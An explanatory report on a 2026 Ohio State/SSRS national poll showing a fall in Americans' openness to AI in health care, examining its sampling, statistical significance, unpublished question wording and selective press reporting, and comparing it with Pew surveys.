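# The 2026 Ohio State survey on openness to AI in health care

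## What the survey reported and how to read it

The Ohio State survey is a national poll of US adults about artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), the academic hospital in Columbus, Ohio, that commissioned the poll, published the latest results on April 7. They show that 42% of adults are open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% when the survey first ran in 2024. Over the same period, the share who believe AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

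The survey's main measure is openness, the share of people who say they are open to AI as part of their own care. It has fallen ten points since 2024, or about a fifth. The share who think AI can make some health processes more efficient fell by a smaller proportion and is still a majority. The 2026 figures imply that at least 13% of adults think this but are not open to AI in their own care. That minimum was already 12% in 2024.

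Ohio State published no breakdown of the other 58%, and some of them may have no opinion rather than refuse AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a report by Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, describes a later poll in which 30% of adults were comfortable with AI in their own health care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment and 60% were uncomfortable, which leaves about one in ten on neither side.

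The hospital's wording also varies. Its release describes the 42% as "open" in one place and "supportive" in another, and the on-screen text in its video, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026), puts the share who are "comfortable" at 40%. These words aren't interchangeable, because people can be open to something that makes them uneasy. The comparison with 2024 uses the 42% figure and the word "open".

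### Who commissioned the poll and who ran it

Ohio State has a stake in the subject because it uses AI in its own clinics. When Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2024) announced the results of the survey's first wave, or round, it devoted much of the announcement to its trial of Microsoft's DAX Copilot. This ambient documentation software listens to a medical visit, with permission, and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check. Twenty-four clinicians tried it in early 2024, and the hospital opened it to all its outpatient providers on July 1. *How OSU Wexner is tackling physicians' 'pajama time'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes plans to extend it to emergency rooms and inpatient care.

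The hospital that sponsored the survey would presumably prefer a public that welcomes AI. Openness fell in 2026, so that preference is unlikely to explain the result. Still, the hospital chose which questions to pay for and which answers to publish. In 2024 it led with popular uses, such as AI taking notes during an appointment, which 70% of adults were comfortable with, though it also reported that 56% found AI in health care a little scary. Ravi Tripathi, who interprets the 2026 fall for the hospital, attributes it to the usual hype cycle of a new technology. He is the hospital's chief health informatics officer and led the note-taking trial, so his view is informed but not independent.

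The polling firm SSRS conducted the interviews and has repeated the headline figures in its own notice of the survey. It chose the sample of 1,007 adults in January 2026 and adjusted the results to match the population. Any influence from the sponsor would therefore come mainly through the questions, and much less through the choice of respondents.

### AI in the clinic and AI at home

Provider-side AI is AI that a doctor, hospital or insurer uses. For example, an app may record a consultation and draft a note within a minute of its end, or software may read a chest scan before the radiologist does. Patients may not notice it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries. The association ran its survey from mid-January to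 early February 2026, the same weeks in which SSRS surveyed the public.

Self-directed use is a person's own use of a chatbot for health information or decisions, outside any clinic. A chatbot is a conversational AI program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. For example, someone who wakes with a pain in their side might describe it to ChatGPT before deciding whether to call a doctor. People can also use chatbots to keep up with a treatment plan. Ohio State's video features Seth Miller, a 33-year-old app developer who used AI after shoulder surgery to build a system that tracks his health data and turns his care team's recommendations into a daily agenda.

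The two differ mostly in how much control the person has. Miller chose his own tool, decided what to put into it and can ignore its output. A patient whose insurer uses AI to judge a claim has none of those choices and depends on human review, in which a clinician checks the AI's output before it takes effect. That clinician may work for the insurer. People who use AI at home usually have no reviewer unless they take the answer to a doctor.

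The Ohio State survey covers both provider-side AI and self-directed use. The question on openness concerns AI "being used as part of their care", which most people would probably take to mean provider-side AI. Other questions concern self-directed use, including the one behind the much-repeated figure of 51% who made an important health decision with AI without consulting a professional. But the phrase "part of their care" does not specify who uses the AI, and a respondent who relies on a chatbot to manage diabetes could reasonably have that in mind. The narrator of Ohio State's video blurs the distinction further by referring to Americans who are comfortable "using AI in their healthcare".

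The distinction between openness to AI in health care and self-directed use matters because openness fell while use rose. A headline about falling "comfort with AI in health care" leaves out the rise in use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults use AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% two years earlier. General use also grew. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

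### How a poll of 1,000 people works

A sample of about a thousand people can represent some 260 million adults only if its members are chosen at random. SSRS keeps a probability-based panel, a standing pool of respondents whom it recruits at random instead of letting people volunteer. SSRS (2026) describes the procedure in a methods report on a July poll of the same type. A contractor draws random home addresses from a regularly updated US Postal Service file, and SSRS invites people at those addresses to join. It also recruits members through random calls to prepaid cellphones. For each poll, SSRS draws a new sample from the panel. Most people answer online, but those who are offline or dislike web surveys can answer an interviewer by telephone.

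The alternative is an opt-in poll, which anyone who comes across it can join. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* cites Pew's warning that such samples may not resemble the wider population. SSRS (2025) ranks polls made up entirely of opt-in respondents as the least accurate kind. SSRS sells the competing product, but the reasoning holds because the people who volunteer for a poll about AI may well be the ones with strong feelings about it.

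Ohio State bought questions on an omnibus survey, a regular poll in which several clients share one sample. SSRS's *National Omnibus Survey* lists prices starting at $1,000 a question. SSRS allows only one client per subject in each round and shuffles the placement of clients' questions, so that questions on banking, for example, do not always come just before those on health. The format suits a short set of questions that a client wants to repeat, but it leaves little room for follow-ups, such as asking people what they pictured when they heard "AI".

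Even a random sample comes out unbalanced because some groups respond more readily than others, and weighting corrects for this. If adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each of them counts double, and each older respondent counts as slightly less than one person. SSRS weights on many traits, including age, sex, education, race, region, party, religion and how often people use the internet. Internet use matters particularly for a poll about AI, because without that adjustment a mostly online panel could easily overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

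The 2026 wave has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points either way, to allow for chance in who was in the sample. The main result of 42% therefore has a range of 38.5% to 45.5%. Margins of error are usually given at 95% confidence, which here means that if SSRS repeated the poll 100 times in the same way, about 95 of the results would fall within 3.5 points of the true figure. The same margin around the 2024 result of 52% gives a range of 48.5% to 55.5%, which does not overlap with the 2026 range.

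The calculation behind the 3.5 points is short:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the poll figure as a proportion, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The remaining term, *d*, is the design effect, which accounts for the information lost when some answers count for more than others. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.34 for a poll on the same omnibus that March, so its 1,031 interviews held about as much information as 770 from an equally weighted random sample. With *d* = 1.34, *p* = 0.42 and *n* = 1,007, the formula gives 0.035, or 3.5 points.

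Besides chance, a poll can be wrong because people interpret a question differently or because those who respond hold different views from those who don't. Pew Research Center's *Understanding error bars in charts* notes that these errors are usually impossible to calculate, so the published margin of error understates the total error. Nonresponse bias is a serious possibility here. About half of the panel members whom SSRS invited in March 2026 completed the poll, but the response rate drops to 2.4% when people who never joined the panel are counted. A low response rate does not prove that a result is biased, but it does make the result depend heavily on the weighting.

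Election polls give a rough idea of the size of the problem because they can be checked against results. The polling analyst Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls with the certified results and found that the real uncertainty was about double the stated margin. Doubling the Ohio State margin would give the 42% figure a range of 35% to 49%. That range is probably too wide, since election pollsters must also predict who will vote and account for people who decide late. Comparisons over time are also less affected by error, because an error that occurs in both waves largely cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other.

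It is unclear which respondents some of the percentages describe. Ohio State reported that 62% of survey participants use AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives the same 62% as a share of "those who use AI". If half of adults use AI, 62% of users is only 31% of adults. CIDRAP's version looks more plausible because barely half of adults in Pew's February poll had ever tried a chatbot, although some respondents may count the AI summaries in a search engine as using AI. The 51% figure on health decisions has the same ambiguity.

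### What the evidence has to settle

The first question is whether openness really fell. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop. A change in the questions, or in what people understand by "AI", could distort the comparison more, and the margin of error would not reflect it.

A real change in national opinion should show up in other polls too, but the early signs are mixed. In June 2026, Yam and colleagues at Pew asked whether AI in health and medicine would lead to better or worse outcomes for patients. The public was split, 37% to 36%, and opinion was largely unchanged from 2022. Pew's question differed from Ohio State's and its comparison covered a different period. Pew also has no reading from 2024, so its comparison would miss a rise in optimism up to that year followed by a fall.

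A single overall figure also doesn't show which uses of AI people object to. In the same Pew survey, 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, with or without human review, while 46% wanted AI to have no part in decisions on insurance claims. A fall in openness might reflect dislike of a few such uses or a less favorable view of all of them.

The growth in self-directed use is the hardest finding to reconcile with the fall in openness, though the two do not contradict each other. With 42% of adults open to AI in their care and 29% consulting it monthly about health, every regular user could be among the open, and openness could have fallen only among people who rarely use a chatbot. It is just as possible that many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms but would still rather their doctor did not use one. Distinguishing these cases takes more than national totals. It requires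 evidence on the same people's habits and attitudes, and on what they get from a chatbot that they do not expect from AI in a clinic.

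## The 2024 and 2026 Ohio State polls compared

The ten-point fall in openness comes from two short polls that SSRS ran 20 months apart in almost the same way. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large. The weak point of the comparison is that Ohio State has not published the wording of the openness question for either poll, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was the same both times.

### How closely the waves match

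SSRS used its Opinion Panel Omnibus for both polls and interviewed nearly the same number of people each time. The details below come from the method notes in Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2024) and Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026).

| | 2024 wave | 2026 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Interview dates | May 17–20, 2024 | January 16–20, 2026 |
| Adults interviewed | 1,006 | 1,007 |
| Interviews by web | 974 | 977 |
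| Interviews by telephone | 32 | 30 |
| Language | English only | English only |
| Margin of error | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points |

People can answer differently when a pollster changes its method, even if their opinions stay the same. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how the center's move from telephone interviews to an online panel, between about 2014 and 2020, complicated some of its trends. Questions on sensitive subjects were among the most affected, along with those where phone respondents had volunteered an answer such as "don't know". Ohio State's comparison avoids this problem because about 97% of respondents answered online in each wave.

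SSRS revised some of its procedures between the waves. In June 2024, three weeks after the first wave, SSRS chose its omnibus samples to represent the country by age, gender, race, education, region, party and language. By March 2026, seven weeks after the second wave, it had adopted probability proportional to size sampling, as Pew Research Center reported for its own poll that month. This method is meant to produce a sample that already resembles the population, so that the weights need not vary much. SSRS had also moved to newer population figures for weighting, mostly from 2025 instead of 2023, and added a check for insincere answers. It still weighted on the same traits.

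These revisions are very unlikely to have caused the fall. Even if one group were 40 points more open to AI than everyone else, a very large gap, its share of the weighted sample would have to shrink by 25 percentage points to lower the national figure by ten points. Weighting prevents shifts of that size in age, education, party or internet use.

Weighting does not directly control for interest in AI, and the people who agree to join a panel may change over time. The omnibus's response rate, counting people who never joined the panel, fell from 2.9% in June 2024 to 2.4% in March 2026. The share of invited members who completed a poll rose slightly over the same period, from 47.5% to 49.9%, so the decline came at the recruitment stage. The panel may have gradually lost people who like new technology, but that loss would have to be very large to explain a ten-point fall in openness by itself.

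### Testing the fall against chance

The margin of 3.5 points applies to a single figure from a single wave. A change between waves has a larger margin, because both figures contain some chance error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that this margin may be larger than readers expect. It is still smaller than the two margins added together, since the errors in two separate samples sometimes cancel out. The correct method is to square the margins, add them and take the square root:

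margin on the change = √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 3.5 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points

Openness fell by 10 points, with a range of about 5 to 15. The share who believe AI can make some health processes more efficient fell by 9 points, with a range of about 4 to 14, so neither range includes zero.

A change in openness has a smaller margin of error than a change in a candidate's lead, because openness is a single share and a lead is the gap between two. In Pew's example, two election polls each have a margin of 3 points, but the change in a candidate's lead between them has a margin of 8 points. When chance puts one candidate too high, it tends to put the other too low, which roughly doubles the error in each poll's lead even before the polls are compared.

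Ohio State did not publish the design effect, *d*, but the published margin implies it. SSRS calculates its margin for a figure of 50%, where chance error is greatest, so the formula for the margin gives:

d = n × (margin / (1.96 × 0.5))² = 1,006 × (0.035 / 0.98)² ≈ 1.28

The 2024 and 2026 waves therefore each provided about as much information as 785 interviews from an equally weighted random sample. SSRS rounds the margin of error to one decimal place, so the true design effect could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.32.

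Other polls on the same panel had similar values. Marquette Law School (2024) reported 1.3 for a poll of 1,005 adults that June. On the omnibus itself, the design effect was 1.33 in June 2024, 1.34 in March 2026 and, according to SSRS, 1.23 in July 2026. SSRS calculates it from the weights:

d = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Here *w* is each respondent's weight and Σ means the sum over all respondents. If everyone has the same weight, *d* is 1, and *d* grows as the weights become more unequal.

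The design effect makes it possible to calculate the standard error of the change, which is the typical size of the chance error in it:

standard error = √(1.28 × 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,006 + 1.28 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 1,007) ≈ 0.025

The standard error of the difference between the two polls is 2.5 points, so the fall in openness is four standard errors. If opinion had not changed, only about 1 in 15,000 pairs of polls like these would differ by that much in either direction. The fall in belief about efficiency is 3.7 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 3,800 pairs.

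Rounding weakens both results a little. Ohio State published whole percentages, so the 52% could be anything from 51.5% to 52.5%, and the 42% anything from 41.5% to 42.5%. The unrounded fall in openness was therefore between 9 and 11 points, and at 9 points the odds are about 1 in 3,000. The fall in belief about efficiency could be as small as 8 points, which gives odds of about 1 in 850.

An error in the assumed design effect would not make chance a plausible explanation either. The design effect would have to exceed 5 for a ten-point fall to be within the margin of error, and the highest published value near either wave is 1.34.

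A stricter check is to double the margin of error, as the record of election polls suggests. The margin for the change between waves would then be 9.8 points. The fall in openness would only just exceed it, and the fall in belief about efficiency would not. This check is probably too strict for a comparison over time, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the two waves having the same errors.

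Within each wave, the same people answered both questions, so the two declines also support each other less than declines from separate samples would. If the 2026 sample happened to include too many people who dislike AI, both figures would be too low.

### What two readings leave open

Two polls cannot show how opinion changed between them. Openness may have declined steadily, held up until late 2025 and then dropped, or risen during 2024 and then fallen more than ten points from its peak. The decline averaged half a point a month, but that average does not show whether openness is still falling.

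It is also unclear how long the attitudes measured in January 2026 lasted. SSRS conducted each wave over a few days, from Friday to Monday in 2024 and from Friday to Tuesday in 2026. A prominent news story about a medical error or a chatbot could have lowered openness to AI that weekend without a lasting effect. A third wave or polls by other organizations would help show whether the drop lasted. Pew Research Center advises waiting to see whether a surprising result appears again. Of 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential race, it would expect about 30 to be wrong by more than their margin of error through chance alone.

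The ten-point fall is a net change. Because the two waves used separate samples, they do not show how many individuals changed their minds. The poll results would be the same if 10% of adults stopped being open to AI and nobody moved the other way, or if 25% stopped and another 15% became open. The first case would suggest a single shift in mood, and the second a lot of uncertainty. Only a survey that interviews the same people twice can distinguish between them.

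The English-only interviews are a smaller concern. SSRS offers clients about 25 extra interviews in Spanish for $100 a question, but Ohio State did not buy them in either wave. The results leave out adults who would answer only in Spanish, although SSRS weights the sample to represent all adults. This could make the 42% slightly wrong as a national figure. If such people were 5% of adults and their openness differed from everyone else's by 20 points, including them would move the result by one point. They were missing from both waves, so their absence did not cause the fall.

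### The unpublished questionnaire

Neither of Ohio State's announcements includes the exact wording of the openness question, its answer options or the questions that came before it. The notice from SSRS, the polling firm, does not include a questionnaire either.

This is a more serious problem than any of the sampling issues. Pew Research Center advises pollsters who want to measure change to keep the wording identical and the context similar, because small differences can have large effects. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% of people favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives, but 44% supported essentially the same policy when the question described it as doctors assisting such patients "in committing suicide".

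The order of questions can matter just as much. In December 2008, Pew asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not. The order alone produced this ten-point difference, which is the same size as the fall in openness.

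Earlier questions could have affected answers about openness in the Ohio State polls. The 2024 questionnaire covered several possible benefits of AI, including fewer errors and shorter waits, along with fear and privacy. The 2026 questionnaire covered people's own use of AI for symptoms, test results and decisions. If the openness question came after these, people in 2024 may have answered it with shorter waits in mind, while people in 2026 may have been thinking about a chatbot's mistakes. Reported openness could then fall without any change in opinion.

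The effect could also go the other way. Pew notes that people who have just answered a specific question sometimes leave that subject out when they answer a general one, to avoid repeating themselves. Then the questions about benefits would have lowered openness in 2024, and the real fall would be larger than ten points. SSRS shuffles its clients' questions, but that would not prevent either effect, because the order within Ohio State's own block stays the same. Neither effect would occur if SSRS asked the openness question first in both waves.

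The answer options could also affect the comparison. The 42% might be people who chose a single "open" option, or the sum of those who chose "very open" and "somewhat open". If the 2026 version added a "not sure" option, some people who would otherwise have chosen "somewhat open" might have chosen that instead. The efficiency question sounds like a statement that people were asked to agree or disagree with. Pew reports that this format attracts extra agreement, especially from people who know less about the subject. The extra agreement would largely cancel out in the comparison, but only if both waves used this format.

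Ohio State's descriptions differ on whether the 2026 survey repeated the 2024 one. In its release, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center refers to the 52% as the result "when this survey first ran in 2024", which implies that it did. The narrator of the medical center's video compares the new results only with "a similar 2024 survey". Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the video's 40% "comfortable" and the release's 42% "open", because both figures come from the same respondents. The medical center either rounded the figure for television, made a mistake, or took the 40% from a separate question about comfort. If the question was separate, its 2024 result is unpublished.

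SSRS most likely asked the same openness question in both polls. The hospital presents the two figures as a trend, and SSRS repeated the comparison in its notice. SSRS recommends its omnibus for tracking opinion over time and reviews every client's questions before interviews begin, so its staff would know why wording matters. But this is an inference from how professional pollsters normally work, and the published material does not confirm it.

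Professional standards call for more disclosure than this. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, sets out its requirements in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Members must publish a question's exact wording with the results, and any earlier material that might reasonably have influenced the answers. They approved this version in June 2026, two months after Ohio State's announcement, so the hospital didn't break the rule, but it is a useful standard for judging the release. The release does meet several of the code's other requirements by giving the sponsor, polling firm, dates, sample size, interview methods and margin of error.

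The missing wording is mainly the hospital's responsibility. SSRS is a charter member of AAPOR's disclosure program, the *Transparency Initiative*, but membership does not oblige a polling firm to publish a client's questionnaire. A firm that only does the interviewing must give the details to the sponsor, which decides whether to release them. A member that reports a trend has to document only the new data, so a fully compliant report on the 2026 wave could still leave out the 2024 questionnaire.

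### Two press releases with almost nothing in common

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center announced the 2024 poll results in August 2024. It opened the announcement by asking whether AI is okay in health care and answered that most Americans believe it is, with a few reservations. The announcement included six results, none of which reappeared in 2026, but not the two results that make up the 2026 trend.

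| Result | 2024 wave | 2026 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Open to AI as part of their care | 52%, published in 2026 | 42% |
| Believe AI can make some health processes more efficient | 64%, published in 2026 | 55% |
| Believe using AI to minimize human errors is important | 75% | Not published |
| Would like AI to reduce wait times | 71% | Not published |
| Comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment | 70% | Not published |
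| Believe AI should improve providers' work-life balance | 66% | Not published |
| Find AI in health care a little scary | 56% | Not published |
| Have concerns about data privacy | 70% | Not published |

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center published a second article about the 2024 poll, *How providers are using AI in health care appointments*, on its health advice site. It gives the same favorable figures and the privacy result, but again omits the 52% and the 64%. It also omits the 56% who found AI a little scary.

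Leaving out the 52% who were open to AI made the public look keener on it than it was. Of the 2024 questions with known results, the one on openness came closest to asking whether AI is acceptable in health care, and it had the lowest favorable result. With a margin of error of 3.5 points, 52% is not certain to be a majority. The hospital supported its claim about "most Americans" with results between 66% and 75%, but most of those didn't measure whether people accept AI in health care. People can think reducing errors is important, or want shorter waits, without wanting AI in their own care. Of those results, only the 70% who were comfortable with AI note-taking showed acceptance of a particular use.

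A reader who saw only the two announcements would therefore overestimate the change. The hospital reported that three-quarters of adults answered one question favorably in 2024 and that 42% answered a different question favorably in 2026. On the only broad question with results from both years, the favorable share fell ten points, from close to an even split.

Most of the 2026 announcement is about people's own use of AI, including the 51% figure on health decisions. The hospital may therefore have dropped the old questions on errors, waits and notes to make room for new ones on symptoms and test results, since each question costs it money and SSRS allows at most 15. That would be an innocent reason for the missing items, because there would be no 2026 results to publish.

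Alternatively, SSRS may have asked some of the old questions again and the hospital did not publish the answers. Those results could change the meaning of the fall. If comfort with note-taking was still 70% in 2026, people had become warier of AI in general but still accepted one of its most common uses in clinics. If it had also dropped to 60%, the cooling was much broader. If fear of AI had declined since 2024, the headline about falling comfort would look doubtful. The published figures are consistent with all three possibilities.

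Selective reporting is common even in academic work, where the standards are stricter than for a press release. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015), in *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, compared the questionnaires from published studies with what the researchers reported. They found that about 80% of the papers left out some experimental conditions or outcomes, which they could establish only because they had the questionnaires.

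### Correcting for the questions nobody has seen

Unpublished results also affect the statistics. The odds of 1 in 15,000 apply only if the hospital planned a single comparison in advance. If it compared many questions and announced the ones that changed most, a striking change was more likely to appear by chance. With the usual threshold of 5%, a pollster who compares 20 questions on which opinion has not changed will find one apparent change on average.

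The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. That number is unknown here, but the omnibus rules limit it. A client can buy up to 15 questions, and SSRS counts a rating scale with up to four items as one question, so Ohio State could have asked at most 60 items. Dividing 5% by 60 gives a threshold of about 1 in 1,200.

Both results pass the threshold for 60 comparisons, with odds of about 1 in 15,000 for the fall in openness and 1 in 3,800 for the fall in belief about efficiency. The fall in openness would pass even if it was only 9 points before rounding, at odds of about 1 in 3,000. Belief about efficiency would narrowly fail if its fall was only 8 points before rounding, at odds of 1 in 850. But assuming 60 repeated items is extreme, because that many would have left no room for the new questions about people's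 own use. With 15 comparisons, the threshold is 1 in 300, and both results pass even with the least favorable rounding.

So the fall in openness remains after a correction for multiple comparisons, but selection could still have exaggerated its size. Suppose the hospital had repeated 20 questions and the true fall on each was 5 points. With a standard error of 2.5 points and independent chance errors, the largest measured fall would be almost 10 points on average. The exaggeration would be smaller in practice, because the same people answered every question and the errors would not be fully independent. But a hospital that picked the largest fall for its headline could still make a moderate decline look dramatic, even if every number it reported was accurate.

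The hospital may have chosen openness for the headline because it is the broadest question in the survey, an obvious choice whatever the result. But it had the same question available in 2024 and led with others. It published the 2024 figure of 52% only when it already knew the 2026 figure of 42%, so nobody can rule out that the size of the drop influenced the choice.

Ohio State already has the material to answer most of these questions, because SSRS gives every omnibus client a weighted data file, cross-tabulations and a methods report. AAPOR expects its members to share such data on request, with identifying details removed, but lets them withhold it for up to a year after publication. By that standard, the 2024 data should have been available on request since August 2025, and the 2026 data should be available from April 2027. The two questionnaires alone would show whether the wording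 or order changed and how many of the 2024 questions SSRS asked again.

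## Other polls that repeated a question over time

Other polls only partly support Ohio State's result. Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on patients' health in December 2022 and again in June 2026. The national answers barely changed, but young adults became much more pessimistic. Personal comfort with AI appears to have fallen nine points in Pew's polls, but Pew added an answer option between the waves that could explain the entire fall. A market research study reported that trust fell eight points from 2024 to 2026, but it gave few details of its method.

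### Pew's national result

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 adults on December 12–18, 2022, and 3,488 on June 22–28, 2026. It drew both samples from its American Trends Panel, a probability-based panel that it recruits by mail from random home addresses. Pew hired SSRS, Ohio State's pollster, to conduct the 2026 interviews, but Ohio State's respondents came from SSRS's own panel.

Unlike Ohio State, Pew Research Center published its questions. Its *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives the full text for the first wave. Pew asked whether using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and recommending treatment would make patients' health outcomes better, worse or not much different. In 2022, 38% chose better, 33% worse and 27% not much different.

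Yam and colleagues report 2026 figures of 37%, 36% and 26%. The three answers add up to 98% in 2022 and 99% in 2026, so few respondents in either year could have chosen a fourth option such as "not sure", and the two sets of answers are comparable.

Yam and colleagues describe opinion as largely unchanged. That is a fair summary, but the optimists' lead did shrink from five points to one. The 2026 wave has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2022 sample was so large that its margin would be only about 1.3 points even with a design effect of 2, so the margin on a change between the waves is small:

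margin on the change = √(1.8² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.2 points

The one-point fall in "better" is well within that margin. The three-point rise in "worse" is slightly outside it, although the rise could be as small as two points before rounding. Pew's samples were easily large enough to detect a ten-point change like Ohio State's, so the lack of one shows that answers to this question did not shift by that much.

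### Young and older adults moved in opposite directions

The average was stable, but opinion changed considerably within some groups. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% to 45%. The share expecting worse health also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Among adults aged 65 and over, the share who expected AI to improve patients' health rose by 8 points to 42%.

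These changes reversed the usual order of the age groups. In Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), men, younger adults and people with more education had the most positive views of AI's effect on patients. In 2026, men and people with more education were still more positive than negative. So were adults over 65, while adults under 30 were among the most pessimistic.

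Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so a 16-point rise in pessimism among them adds about 3 points to the national figure, as much as the entire national rise. Any increases and decreases among people aged 30 and over must therefore have roughly canceled out. The changes among Hispanic and Black adults partly reflect the same rise among young adults, because both groups are younger than the population as a whole.

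A similar calculation shows that optimism declined among people under 65. People over 65 are a little more than a fifth of adults, so their 8-point gain alone would have raised the national share expecting better health by almost 2 points. That share instead fell by a point, so it must have fallen by 3 or 4 points among younger adults.

Chance can't explain the 16-point rise among the youngest adults. The margin of error is larger for a subgroup, but even if only half as many people under 30 took part in each wave as their share of the population would suggest, the margin on the change would be about 7 points.

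New people entering the age group can't be the main reason for the change either. Three and a half years passed between the waves, so a little under a third of those under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the first survey. If the rest had kept the group's 2022 views, about 84% of the newcomers would have had to expect worse health to bring the group's share to 45%. It is much more likely that many people who were already adults in 2022 changed their minds. Pew could check this by comparing the answers of any panel members who took part in both waves.

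The age pattern makes Ohio State's result harder to explain. If the under-30s alone had caused a ten-point national fall in openness, their own openness would have had to fall by about 50 points. The decline Ohio State measured must therefore have included many people over 30, whose views of patient outcomes hardly changed on average in Pew's surveys. Ohio State could check how openness changed by age in the cross-tabulations that SSRS supplies to its clients. If openness also fell sharply among older adults, that would suggest the two polls were measuring different things.

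### Why the fall in comfort may not be real

Pew Research Center's question on comfort is closer to Ohio State's question than Pew's question on outcomes is, because it asks about a person's own care. In December 2022, Pew asked how people would feel if their health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% said they would be comfortable and 60% uncomfortable. In June 2026, 30% said they would be comfortable, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 10% were not sure (Pasquini, 2026, *Appendix*).

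The comfortable share fell by nine points, almost matching Ohio State's decline, but the uncomfortable share did not change. The two results differ because the 2022 question had no "not sure" option. In that year, 7% chose very comfortable, 32% somewhat comfortable, 37% somewhat uncomfortable and 23% very uncomfortable, and only 1% did not answer.

Many people will pick "not sure" if a pollster offers it but will choose a side otherwise. For example, in its 2022 survey, Pew asked 5,511 people how much of an advance AI chatbots were for mental health support, and 47% chose "not sure". It then asked the same people whether they would want to use such a chatbot themselves, without offering that option, and only 1% gave no answer.

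The effect on the comfort question depends on how the unsure 10% would have answered in 2026 if they'd had to choose:

| Assumption about the unsure 10% | Comfortable in 2026 | Change from 39% in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All would have chosen comfortable | 40% | +1 point |
| They would have split like the "somewhat" answers in 2022 | About 35% | About −4 points |
| All would have chosen uncomfortable | 30% | −9 points |

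The middle assumption is the most plausible, because people with mild views are the most likely to switch to "not sure". In 2022, 32% were somewhat comfortable and 37% somewhat uncomfortable, so a little under half of the unsure would have said they were comfortable. On that assumption, comfort fell by about 4 points and discomfort rose by about 5. The result is similar if the unsure are left out, since comfort fell from 39% to 33% of those who took a side.

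For comfort to have stayed the same, nine-tenths of the unsure would have had to lean toward comfort, which is possible. Men's answers followed the national pattern. In each wave, 54% of men were uncomfortable, while the comfortable share fell from 46% to 36% and 10% became unsure. The totals are consistent with two explanations. Nearly everyone who chose "not sure" might otherwise have been comfortable, or the new option might have drawn people evenly from both sides while discomfort was growing.

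The wording may also have changed. The heading on Pasquini's table refers to a doctor who "used" AI, while the 2022 question was about a provider who "relied on" it. Relying on AI sounds as though it replaces some of the doctor's judgment, so the newer wording, if it had any effect, should have made people more comfortable. But table headings often shorten the question, and a local news report, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), uses "relied on" for the 2026 result.

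The comparison between age groups is more reliable, because the new "not sure" option drew a similar share of each, between 9% and 11% in 2026. That year, 23% of adults under 30 were comfortable, compared with 34% of those 65 and over. In 2022, younger adults had been more open to AI in their own care than older ones. The reversal on patient outcomes therefore also appears on personal comfort, and the new option cannot have produced it.

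### The doctor-patient relationship and the security of records

The same problem affects two other subjects that Pew covered in both years. On one of them, AI's effect on patients' relationships with their providers, ignoring the unsure makes opinion seem to have become more favorable to AI. In 2022, 57% expected AI to make these relationships worse and 13% expected it to make them better. In 2026, Yam and colleagues found 47% and 10%.

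*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* reports that between 22% and 32% of respondents were unsure on each of five measures of AI's effects, including its effect on the relationship between patients and doctors. The 47% who expected that relationship to get worse were therefore between 60% and 69% of those with an opinion. The equivalent figure for 2022, when the question had no "unsure" option, is 58%. So opinion was about the same as before or more negative, and the apparent improvement comes from the extra option.

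On the security of health information, the change is too large for the new option to explain:

| Expected effect of AI | December 2022 | June 2026 | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 38% better, 33% worse | 37% better, 36% worse | None apparent |
| Relationship between patients and providers | 13% better, 57% worse | 10% better, 47% worse | "Not sure" added |
| Security or privacy of health information | 22% better, 37% worse | 8% better, 51% worse | "Not sure" added, and wording may differ |

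Adding a "not sure" option should by itself have lowered the share who chose "worse", because some people pick it over the other answers. But that share rose by 14 points, and among people with an opinion it rose from 37% to at least 65%.

Part of the rise could still come from a change in wording. The 2022 question was about "the security of patients' personal health records", which suggests hackers breaking into a hospital database. For 2026, Yam and colleagues refer to the security of patient health information, and the local news report describes the same result as a concern about privacy. Health information is broader than health records and could include what people type into a chatbot. Privacy is also broader than security, because a company can misuse data that nobody has stolen.

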